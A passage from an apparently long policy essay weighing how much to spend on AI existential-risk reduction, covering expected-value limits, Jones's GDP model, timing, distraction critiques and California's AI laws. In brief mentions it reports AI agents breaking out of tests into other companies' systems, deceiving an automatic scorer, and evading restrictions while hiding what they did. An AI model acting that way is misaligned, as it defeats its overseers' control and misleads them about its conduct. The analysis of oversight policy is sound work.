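Insurers have records of house fires, but nobody has records of claim C, so the following inputs are only illustrative. Let h be 5%, r be 1% and D be $10 trillion, about a third of what the United States produces in a year. For p, take the earlier estimates of the chance that AGI arrives within five years, 11% from the expert panel's dates and 44% from the Metaculus date. Assume for now that the work would be ready at once and would protect people for those five years. The limits are

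0.11 × 0.05 × 0.01 × $10 trillion = $550 million

0.44 × 0.05 × 0.01 × $10 trillion = $2.2 billion

The total to compare with these limits includes both the funder's own spending and the measure's burden on other people, such as customers who have to wait for a product.

The two limits differ by a factor of four because forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive. The other inputs are much less certain than the arrival date. If h could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%, and r anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the limit at p = 11% runs from $5.5 million to $55 billion, a factor of 10,000.

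A funder can also start from the cost and work out how likely the system would have to be:

break-even p = cost / (h × r × D)

With the same inputs, h × r × D is $5 billion. A $100 million programme breaks even at a probability of 2%, so it is worth paying for on either forecast. A $1 billion programme breaks even at 20%, so it is worth paying for on the 44% forecast but not on the 11% one. A $10 billion programme would need a probability of 200%, so no forecast could justify it. The funder has to choose between the two forecasts only if the programme costs between $550 million and $2.2 billion.

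When r is the main unknown, it can make sense to pay for research to estimate it. Suppose the $1 billion programme relies on a method that has a 10% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and otherwise does nothing. On average r is 1%, so at p = 11% the programme is worth $550 million and the funder should turn it down. But if the method works, the programme is worth $5.5 billion, or $4.5 billion more than it costs. A pilot study that reliably showed whether the method works would therefore be worth up to 10% of $4.5 billion, or $450 million. Real pilots are less reliable, but they also cost far less than $450 million.

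### Jones's estimate for a whole economy

If everyone could die, $10 trillion is far too low a value for the loss. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value preventing one death when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 per person that the US economy produces in a year. Jones adds that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

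His model has a single danger of extinction, which arrives at the end of a ten-year period. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. If they spend x on reducing it, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−αx</sup>

Here δ<sub>0</sub> is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α measures how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, δ<sub>0</sub> is 1% and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. He gives no weight to future generations.

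With these inputs, the best choice in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives other answers:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
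| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Spending falls both when money works badly, because it buys little, and when money works very well, because less of it is enough.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, where the risk was very small or the money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

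The baseline result fails a check against the simple rule. By Jones's rough estimate, removing the whole 1% risk would be worth a little over 10% of GDP a year for ten years. Yet in the baseline, people spend 15.8% of GDP a year and remove only a third of the risk. Spending a full year's GDP costs each person about $85,000 and lowers their chance of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. In this March 2025 draft, Jones appears to measure the value of life in years of income but the spending in decades of income, which would make safety look ten times cheaper than it is.

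Correcting this doesn't remove the case for spending. The return rises in proportion to the risk, so at a risk of 5% the first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although those estimates weren't limited to the next ten years. The return would also be higher if the first few billion dollars were unusually effective, as they might be in a field with little research so far. But a 1% risk doesn't justify spending a large share of GDP if the spending is only as effective as Jones's baseline assumes.

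Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similarly large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction, even if its probability is about 1%, an estimate they associate with Yann LeCun. They assume that the payment removes the danger completely (r = 100%), so their figure is the value of perfect safety, which nobody can currently provide.

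Other economists have questioned different inputs. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what the system would gain by it. This is a doubt about h in the rule. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, asks what the money would buy. People knew what they were paying for during the pandemic, but many AI safety proposals would also change how fast companies develop AI, so their cost is hard to separate from the cost of slower progress. He also suspects that the survey's wording and respondents' overconfidence affected its probabilities.

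Governments don't behave as though they accepted Jones's valuation. In her reply, Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly, then compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She puts the cost of US asteroid defence generously at $3 billion and guesses that it halved the danger, lowering each American's chance of dying over ten years by about 12 in a million. With 340 million Americans, that comes to

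$3 billion / (0.000012 × 340 million) = about $0.75 million per life

Jones uses $7.5 million for the same ten-year horizon, because people will have fewer years left by the time the danger arrives. One explanation for the gap is that a country that deflects an asteroid pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so each country is tempted to leave the job to others. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse with AI, because a country that holds back also gives up income. Her comparison is good evidence about what governments will pay, but governments may be spending too little on asteroids.

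### Working now or later

So far the work has been ready at once. If it takes five years, it can't help with a system that arrives in the meantime. Suppose it then gives five years of protection. The useful p is the chance that the system arrives between five and ten years from now, which comes from the same constant-chance model as the 11% and 44%:

| Median wait | Chance of arrival in years 5 to 10 | Spending limit |
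|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | about $150 million |
| 6 years | 25% | about $1.2 billion |
| 24 years, after the panel's 80% | 9% | about $470 million |

The shortest forecast gives the lowest spending limit, because the system would probably arrive before the work was finished. Someone who expects the system next year has a strong reason to fund quick measures but only a weak reason to start a five-year programme, unless partial results would also be useful.

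Starting early has a different drawback, because the work may not fit the system people finally build. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord called this nearsightedness and imagined a woman who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that the main danger lay elsewhere, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

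He thought other kinds of work gained from an early start:

- **Course setting** means finding out which problems matter and moving people to them. An early correction saves more wasted effort.
- **Self-improvement** includes training and better-run organisations, which go on paying off for years.
- **Growth** means increasing the money or people available later. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work.

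He was less sure about a fourth reason for starting early, that some research has to happen in sequence, just as builders can't put up the tenth storey before the ninth, however many of them are hired. Early specific research can also show whether a danger is credible, which helps with course setting.

Ord recommended concentrating on preparation during the decade to 2024 because he expected most of the danger from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. Someone who accepts the panel's median of 2050 still expects to wait nearly as long as he did. If AGI is six years away, recruits have much less time to train and then do the work, so specific research should take a larger share of the money. Such research is also a better fit than it was in 2014, because researchers can now test their ideas on capable AI agents.

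In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), the economist Robin Hanson makes the best-known case for waiting. He argues that people have usually learned to control a technology from the details of how it works, which they can't know far in advance. Meanwhile, unspent money can grow. At 5% a year after inflation, $100 million becomes about $163 million in ten years.

Hanson expects AI to improve gradually, with many competing suppliers, so that people can deal with most problems as they appear. If an AI that schedules a firm's taxis stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. Owners already deal with managers who stop obeying them, and liability insurance can cover much of the harm to bystanders.

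In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson compared early work on AI safety to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought a research field was worth building only shortly before people needed it. He also worried that years of early warnings would lead the public to ignore the subject by the time the danger was real.

Hanson makes an exception for dangerous systems that could appear suddenly. People would have to prepare for these early even if the average wait were 200 years, because the chance of one arriving next year would still be half a per cent. He doubts that a system will appear this suddenly, since most innovation consists of many small steps.

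His case was stronger in 2019, when he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Even the panel's slow forecast implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If building a field takes ten years, now is close to the "shortly before" he recommends. He also assumes that owners will notice quickly, but OpenAI took days to notice the July attack. He was right, though, that detail is valuable. Investigators learned things from the transcripts of that attack that nobody could have worked out in 2014, such as how agents would try to deceive an automatic scorer.

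Even gradual progress may give too little warning for work with a long lead time.

Another reason to wait until the last moment is that the latest AI systems could help with the safety research. But *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that developers would then have to choose between a possible catastrophe and the certain loss of their profits, and that they probably wouldn't judge the risk rationally under such pressure. A funder who plans to rely on late work should therefore make sure somebody will be free to do it.

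### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Anyone can make p × h × r × D as large as they like by choosing a large enough D. In the extreme case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. You hardly believe him, but he can keep raising the reward until its expected value exceeds the money in the wallet.

The same thing can happen with extinction. Suppose 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future if humanity survives, and value each life at $10 million, so D is $10<sup>23</sup>. A project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then be worth $100 billion. But nobody could tell such a project from one that did nothing, or from one that raised the chance of extinction by the same amount.

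The objection applies when the decision depends on a probability too small for any evidence to distinguish it from zero. To check for this, a funder can set the tiny probability to zero, or count only people alive today, and see whether the programme still looks worthwhile. Jones's baseline calculation leaves out huge future populations. *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (Ord, 2014) presents a simple model in which reducing existential risk is very valuable but not overwhelmingly so.

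Most published estimates of the risk from AI are far above one in a trillion. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists several, including Ord's estimate of about 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI this century and a survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Growiec and Prettner put 1% at the bottom of the range among AI experts. Chevalier, however, notes that some experts give odds as low as those of an asteroid disaster. NASA puts the yearly chance of a strike by an asteroid that might end civilisation at about 1 in 700,000. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is that low has more reason to worry about the objection.

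In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replies to the objection by pointing out that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". The title sums up the principle that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. He concludes that dismissing the danger requires far better evidence than taking it seriously.

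The principle is sound for deciding what to investigate but less helpful for deciding how much to spend, because taking a danger seriously may cost no more than the calculation that ruled out igniting the atmosphere. A large probability estimate can also be a poor one, since Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of extinction forecasts applies to a 10% guess as much as to a one-in-a-trillion guess.

Even if the overall danger is large, one project may remove only a tiny share of it. That alone is no reason to reject the project. If 1,000 grants of $1 million would together remove 1% of the risk, each would remove 0.001% on average. Donors to a vaccination campaign also each pay for a small part of it, but they have good evidence that the campaign works. A safety researcher who can't show that the combined effort would work is asking the funder to trust an estimate that nobody can distinguish from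 zero.

### Money that could go to present harms

A programme can be worth more than it costs and still be the wrong choice if the same money would do more good elsewhere. Nordmann made a similar point about scarce ethical attention. Critics of AI safety go further and say talk of extinction draws effort away from the harms AI is already causing.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of an all-powerful machine attracts investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. The philosopher David Thorstad added that political leaders can use distant dangers to distract from their failure to deal with present ones. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the warnings as a diversion by people who are also investing heavily in AI companies. An essay in Undark suggests that AI companies have a motive to warn about a hypothetical threat,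 because doing so demands far less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harm their products do now. A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made the milder point that stories about AGI are vivid and easy to discuss, but that doesn't make AGI the greatest risk.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out these complaints as a formal "Distraction Argument":

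1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it lets companies direct public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
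3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains this better than talk of extinction does. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing down risks. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk.

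Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is largely unsupported. They accept that some distraction is possible, because work such as cleaning biased material out of training data may help with present harms but do nothing about extinction. The paper isn't neutral, since one of its seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development. Its examples show that politicians still act on present harms, but not whether they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

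Researchers can make that comparison by experiment, at least for public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States in February 2024, the second 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain that May, and the third 4,800 in the United States that June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

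The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. If the Distraction Argument were right about public concern, the ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

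The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same adjustment, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which is hard to reconcile with a 0.42-point fall. Every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

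This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about years of news coverage, or about the ministers and foundation directors who control budgets. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about fraud, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both. To find out whether safety research takes money from work on present harms, researchers would have to compare budgets over time and trace where the new money came from. The source matters because a donor who would otherwise have paid for a telescope doesn't reduce spending on fraud by funding safety research instead.

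When the money does come from one budget, the funder has to compare what each programme achieves per dollar. Suppose a foundation has $100 million and two proposals, each costing that much, again with invented numbers. The first would prevent 4% of AI-enabled fraud for five years. If that fraud costs $5 billion a year, the programme saves $1 billion, or $10 per dollar. The second is the safety programme from the start of the section, which is worth $550 million, or $5.50 per dollar, at p = 11% and $22 per dollar at p = 44%. The foundation should therefore choose the fraud programme on the lower forecast and the safety programme on the higher one. Both programmes are worth more than they cost on either forecast, but the foundation has to estimate the date to choose between them.

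## Choosing measures that fit the evidence, and revising them

The less a measure costs and the more easily people can undo it, the less evidence they need before adopting it. A research grant and a ban can cost the same, but the grant is much easier to stop, so a spending limit isn't enough to decide between them.

A short calculation shows how much less. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the loss from adopting the measure if it isn't, and M the loss the measure would prevent, after its own cost, if it is. Adopting the measure is better on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

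p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a rule that makes companies report incidents costs $20 million in paperwork and would prevent $2 billion of damage if the danger is real. It is worth adopting if the probability that the danger is real is above 1%. A year's halt to training new models might cost $100 billion and, if the danger is real, save $400 billion more than it costs, so it needs a probability above 20%. If regulators could find out within three months that the danger wasn't real and lift the halt, a false alarm would cost only $25 billion, and the required probability would fall to about 6%. These figures are invented, but in any such case, being able to end the halt early makes it easier to justify.

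A temporary measure has to be reversible in practice. Letting it expire doesn't bring back engineers who have moved abroad, and once a law requires audits, auditors have a reason to lobby for keeping it. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, since a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them.

In rough order, from the measures that need least evidence to those that need most:

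| Measure | Cost if the danger isn't real | How easily people can undo it | Evidence that can justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | The grant | It ends with the grant | A stated mechanism, even a theoretical one |
| Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Paperwork | Easily | The same |
| Published safety plans and test results | Staff time, some trade secrets | Easily, except for the secrets | Theory and a trend towards the capability |
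| Outside audits | Fees, delay, access to secrets | Less easily once a profession depends on them | Worrying behaviour in tests |
| Safeguards on a product | A slower or less useful product | Fairly easily in software | Tests that can't rule out serious harm |
| Limits on who may use a system, or where | Benefits that customers lose | With difficulty | Behaviour in real systems, or strong tests for a severe harm |
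| A halt to development | Lost progress, perhaps a lost lead | In a day, but nobody recovers the time | Strong evidence of a severe danger close at hand |

The order can vary from case to case. The US government stopped federal funding for creating mirror life even though the evidence was mostly extrapolation, because researchers gave up little and nobody could have recalled the organism once it was released.

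### The evidence dilemma

Waiting usually brings better evidence, but the harm may come at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that acting too early can waste money and also entrench measures that don't work. Legislators who have just passed a weak safety law may also feel that they have dealt with the subject.

The dilemma is sharper for AI than for most technologies because the systems change faster than people can study them. If the length of task that agents can manage doubles every four months and a study takes 18 months to appear, the agents available at publication can handle tasks about 23 times (2<sup>4.5</sup>) as long as the agents it studied could. Its findings may still be right, but a legislator has to guess how far they apply to the newer agents.

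A legislature can ease the dilemma, though not remove it. It can start with measures that would do little harm if they proved unnecessary, favor those that produce evidence, and prepare the expensive ones in advance in case the evidence shows greater risk.

### California and "hypothetical" risks

California's politicians argued over the dilemma in public in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test them for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable steps to prevent it, submit to outside audits and be able to shut the models down.

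Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected to the bill in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She complained that it concentrated on "hypothetical risks rather than demonstrable risks" such as misinformation and discrimination, and that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. She also pointed out that it made developers' liability depend on standardised tests that didn't exist yet, but she supported its protection for whistleblowers and its plan for publicly funded computing.

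Four days later, Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the bill was about new pathogens and attacks on the power grid, not a robot uprising. He listed nine other pending bills on deepfakes, discrimination and similar harms. As for the missing tests, he thought a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything.

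Wiener had the better argument in the first exchange, because a legislature that considers bills one at a time can pass a bill about pathogens without neglecting fraud. Lofgren's point about the tests was stronger, because a company can't reliably obey a rule if nobody knows how to measure compliance. That was a reason to fund the tests and postpone liability, but a much weaker reason to drop the duty to look for risks.

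Experts didn't agree either. The 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called the bill "the bare minimum" for effective regulation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He never used the word "hypothetical", though people often remember the veto as a rejection of hypothetical risks. His main complaint was that the bill selected models by their cost and size, so it would burden harmless uses of large models and miss small, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous. He also refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Taken literally, that standard requires a well-supported trend, which is much less than recorded harm. But he didn't say what trend would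 have been enough, so nobody could tell when the objection would no longer apply.

### What California did next

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they delivered *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. In it, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill, but they accepted modelling and other predictions as evidence, along with the results of deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. They reasoned that the science of testing AI is not mature enough to insist on randomised trials, as medicine can.

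They also reported what had changed in the nine months since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test, and OpenAI expected its models would soon be able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Newsom had asked for evidence of this kind of trajectory. The evidence still left open how much the models added to what a determined person could find with a search engine. Bommasani and colleagues call this added risk the marginal risk, and wanted policymakers to put it at the centre of their reasoning.

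The law that followed, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls it the legislature's "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it applies to developers who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500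 million threshold.

SB 53 is near the top of the table of measures. The legislature left out the outside audits and mostly asked companies to write and submit documents. In February, Wiener told an audience it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

Then, over the summer, AI agents broke out of their tests and into other companies' systems. In September Newsom signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that they don't require any developer to hire one. Nine days later he ordered state agencies to propose stronger rules, some of which had been in the bill he vetoed. One reason, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new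 AI safety plans* (2026), was that SB 53 generally requires reports only of incidents involving death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and campaigners wanted a lower threshold that would cover incidents like the summer's hackings.

The agencies' proposals came out in November. They include compulsory testing by licensed auditors, incident reports within 48 hours, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) also lists a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported on 26 November that Newsom wanted legislators to pass the new rules within 30 days, before he left office.

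The proposal distinguishes between creating a power to shut down AI models and using it. Creating the power causes little disruption, though Lofgren had warned that nobody would build a business on a model that somebody might switch off. A shutdown itself would be very disruptive, so the proposed standard for ordering one is high. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, says officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed. A developer could challenge the order in court, but would have to obey it in the meantime.

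Wiener sees these events as support for his 2024 bill. They support parts of it, but the harm wasn't the one he had stressed, and an off switch wouldn't have helped OpenAI during the days when it didn't know its agents were attacking anyone. Fast reporting inside and outside the company might have helped. The veto's defenders can say that California lost little by waiting, since the damage was limited and the legislature can now write rules based on a real case. That defence works for harms like July's, which people can repair, but not for a first incident that nobody could reverse.

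### Strong evidence first, or rules that produce evidence

A more general dispute among researchers lay behind the one in California. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published by seventeen researchers in 2024, argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks behind it should meet a high standard. Its first author, Rishi Bommasani, later became a lead writer of the California report.

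Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from ever getting that evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. A shortage of evidence can be a good reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner.

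Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules that would produce evidence. For example, governments could register the most capable models and require developers to report incidents, document how they would shut a system down, and let outsiders assess the risks. In February 2025, they found that the European Union had nine of these rules fully in place, while the United States, Britain and Canada each had only the one that calls for a government institute to study AI.

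The best argument for legally requiring companies to record the dangers they find is that the missing evidence won't emerge on its own. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023, and companies have little reason to volunteer such reports. Lawyers commonly warn engineers against putting dangers in writing, because an opponent may use the memo in court. If the law requires every company to keep these records, a careful company is no longer at a disadvantage for keeping them.

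Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare an open letter that Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom with statements from people who opposed action on tobacco and climate change. The wording is similar, but tobacco companies were disputing a large body of evidence about a product that millions of people already smoked, while the members of Congress were writing about harms that hadn't occurred. People can misuse demands for evidence, but that doesn't make every such demand dishonest. Casper and colleagues' complaint about disclosure is fairer, because five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and the article didn't list those ties.

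The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. The seventeen also wanted a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although they didn't give regulators a particular role in these. The California report then recommended that policymakers generate evidence through disclosure and reporting. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify delaying a substantive rule, though they don't think it always does. Alondra Nelson, one of the seventeen, was also one of the four outside experts who advised on California's November proposals. She could support both the seventeen's position and the proposals without contradiction, because officials would need strong evidence each time they used the shutdown power.

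They still differ over compulsion and burden. Casper and colleagues call the downside of making a few extra companies register "practically negligible", which is reasonable for registration but less so for an audit that delays a release and gives outsiders access to trade secrets. Incident reports are useful only if someone competent reads them, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the July attack show, so a state that requires them also has to pay for people who can tell which ones matter.

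### A legal test from a case about animal feed

Judges have had to decide how much evidence a precaution needs. In 1998 the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related medicines ineffective. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health, and Pfizer, which made the drug, sued.

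The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002, in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99). It held that authorities may not base a preventive measure on a "purely hypothetical" approach to risk, meaning scientifically unverified conjecture. They need not wait for conclusive proof of a risk, but the data available at the time must adequately support its existence. Authorities may also depart from their scientific advisers' conclusion if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard.

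Under the Pfizer test, an official can't justify a ban just by saying that nobody has disproved a danger, but doesn't have to prove the danger either. Unauthorised entry by AI agents would easily meet the test, since it has happened. Loss of control is a harder case, because tests and the July attack support the early steps, but nobody has comparable data for the claim that people would be unable to recover. On that evidence, a court might well accept compulsory monitoring and reject a permanent ban, because EU judges also ask whether a measure is proportionate.

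The test has limits as a guide for AI. It doesn't bind courts in California, and the word "adequately" gives judges wide discretion. The Pfizer case concerned a drug already used on farms, and scientists could directly study its effects on bacteria.

### Promises that depend on what people observe

When the evidence isn't strong enough to justify an expensive measure, a developer or a government can promise to adopt it if the evidence reaches a stated point. This conditional commitment lets people who disagree about the future agree on a plan. A sceptic who thinks the evidence will never reach that point gives up little by making the promise.

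The commitment "We will respond appropriately if our models become dangerous" is useless because the company decides afterwards what "dangerous" and "appropriately" meant. A better one might read: "If an agent completes 5 of 20 simulated break-ins without human help, we will cut off all agents' internet access within 24 hours and keep it off until an auditor appointed by the state confirms that new barriers stop such break-ins." This version has an observable trigger, a specific measure, a check by someone outside the company, and a condition for ending the measure.

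The trigger must come well before the danger, because safeguards take time. If an ability doubles every d months and the safeguard takes L months to install, the trigger should be no higher than

danger level / 2<sup>L/d</sup>

Suppose, for illustration, that agents become dangerous when they can manage tasks that take a person 64 hours, and that the safeguard takes six months to prepare. If the task length agents can manage doubles every four months, the trigger for starting work should be about 23 hours. If progress speeds up and the doubling time falls to two months, the trigger should be eight hours, or four if tests might also miss half of an agent's true ability. METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so a 23-hour trigger would have been hard to check. By May 2026 the best agents had passed the two lower triggers, so a developer who accepted the assumptions behind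 either one would already have had to start work.

Some companies do leave a safety margin. Bommasani and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an "early warning" threshold for cyberattacks, meaning a later version might reach the critical level within months. Anthropic said in February 2025 that its next model might well need stronger protection against helping people make weapons. In May it added that protection to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed it. Under that standard, a company adds a safeguard unless it can show the model is safe without it, which suits safeguards that do little harm if they prove unnecessary.

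OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, gives five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal route from the AI's ability to the harm.
- **Measurable:** testers can assess the ability.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people couldn't have caused the harm in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
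- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is felt at once, or nobody can practically put it right.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself met all five criteria. The criteria are sensible filters against speculation, and "plausible" requires much the same thing as a stated route to an unbuilt system. The second criterion is the risky one, because a danger can be just as large when testers don't know how to measure it. OpenAI placed autonomous replication and undermining safeguards in a lower group, for further research. A year later its agents were getting round their restrictions and hiding what they had done. In August 2026 Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company would revise its rules.

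A commitment is also only as firm as the procedure for changing it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough by its own standards, but it removed the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But a close race is also when a pause is most likely to be needed. Anthropic had carried out the less demanding part of its policy by adding safeguards in 2025, but it removed the promise to pause before anyone could learn whether it would keep it.

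Anyone who had put off their own safety work because they expected Anthropic to pause was therefore relying on a promise that Anthropic could withdraw. A stronger promise would require a year's notice or an outside body's consent before any change. Governments can also write the commitment into law. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report* notes that most such measures were still voluntary. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and penalises false statements about following it, but lets them choose the thresholds.

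Checking is the part companies most often do themselves. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they will be invited back. Under the November proposals, the state would license auditors and might also assign them to companies.

### Whether later checkpoints leave time

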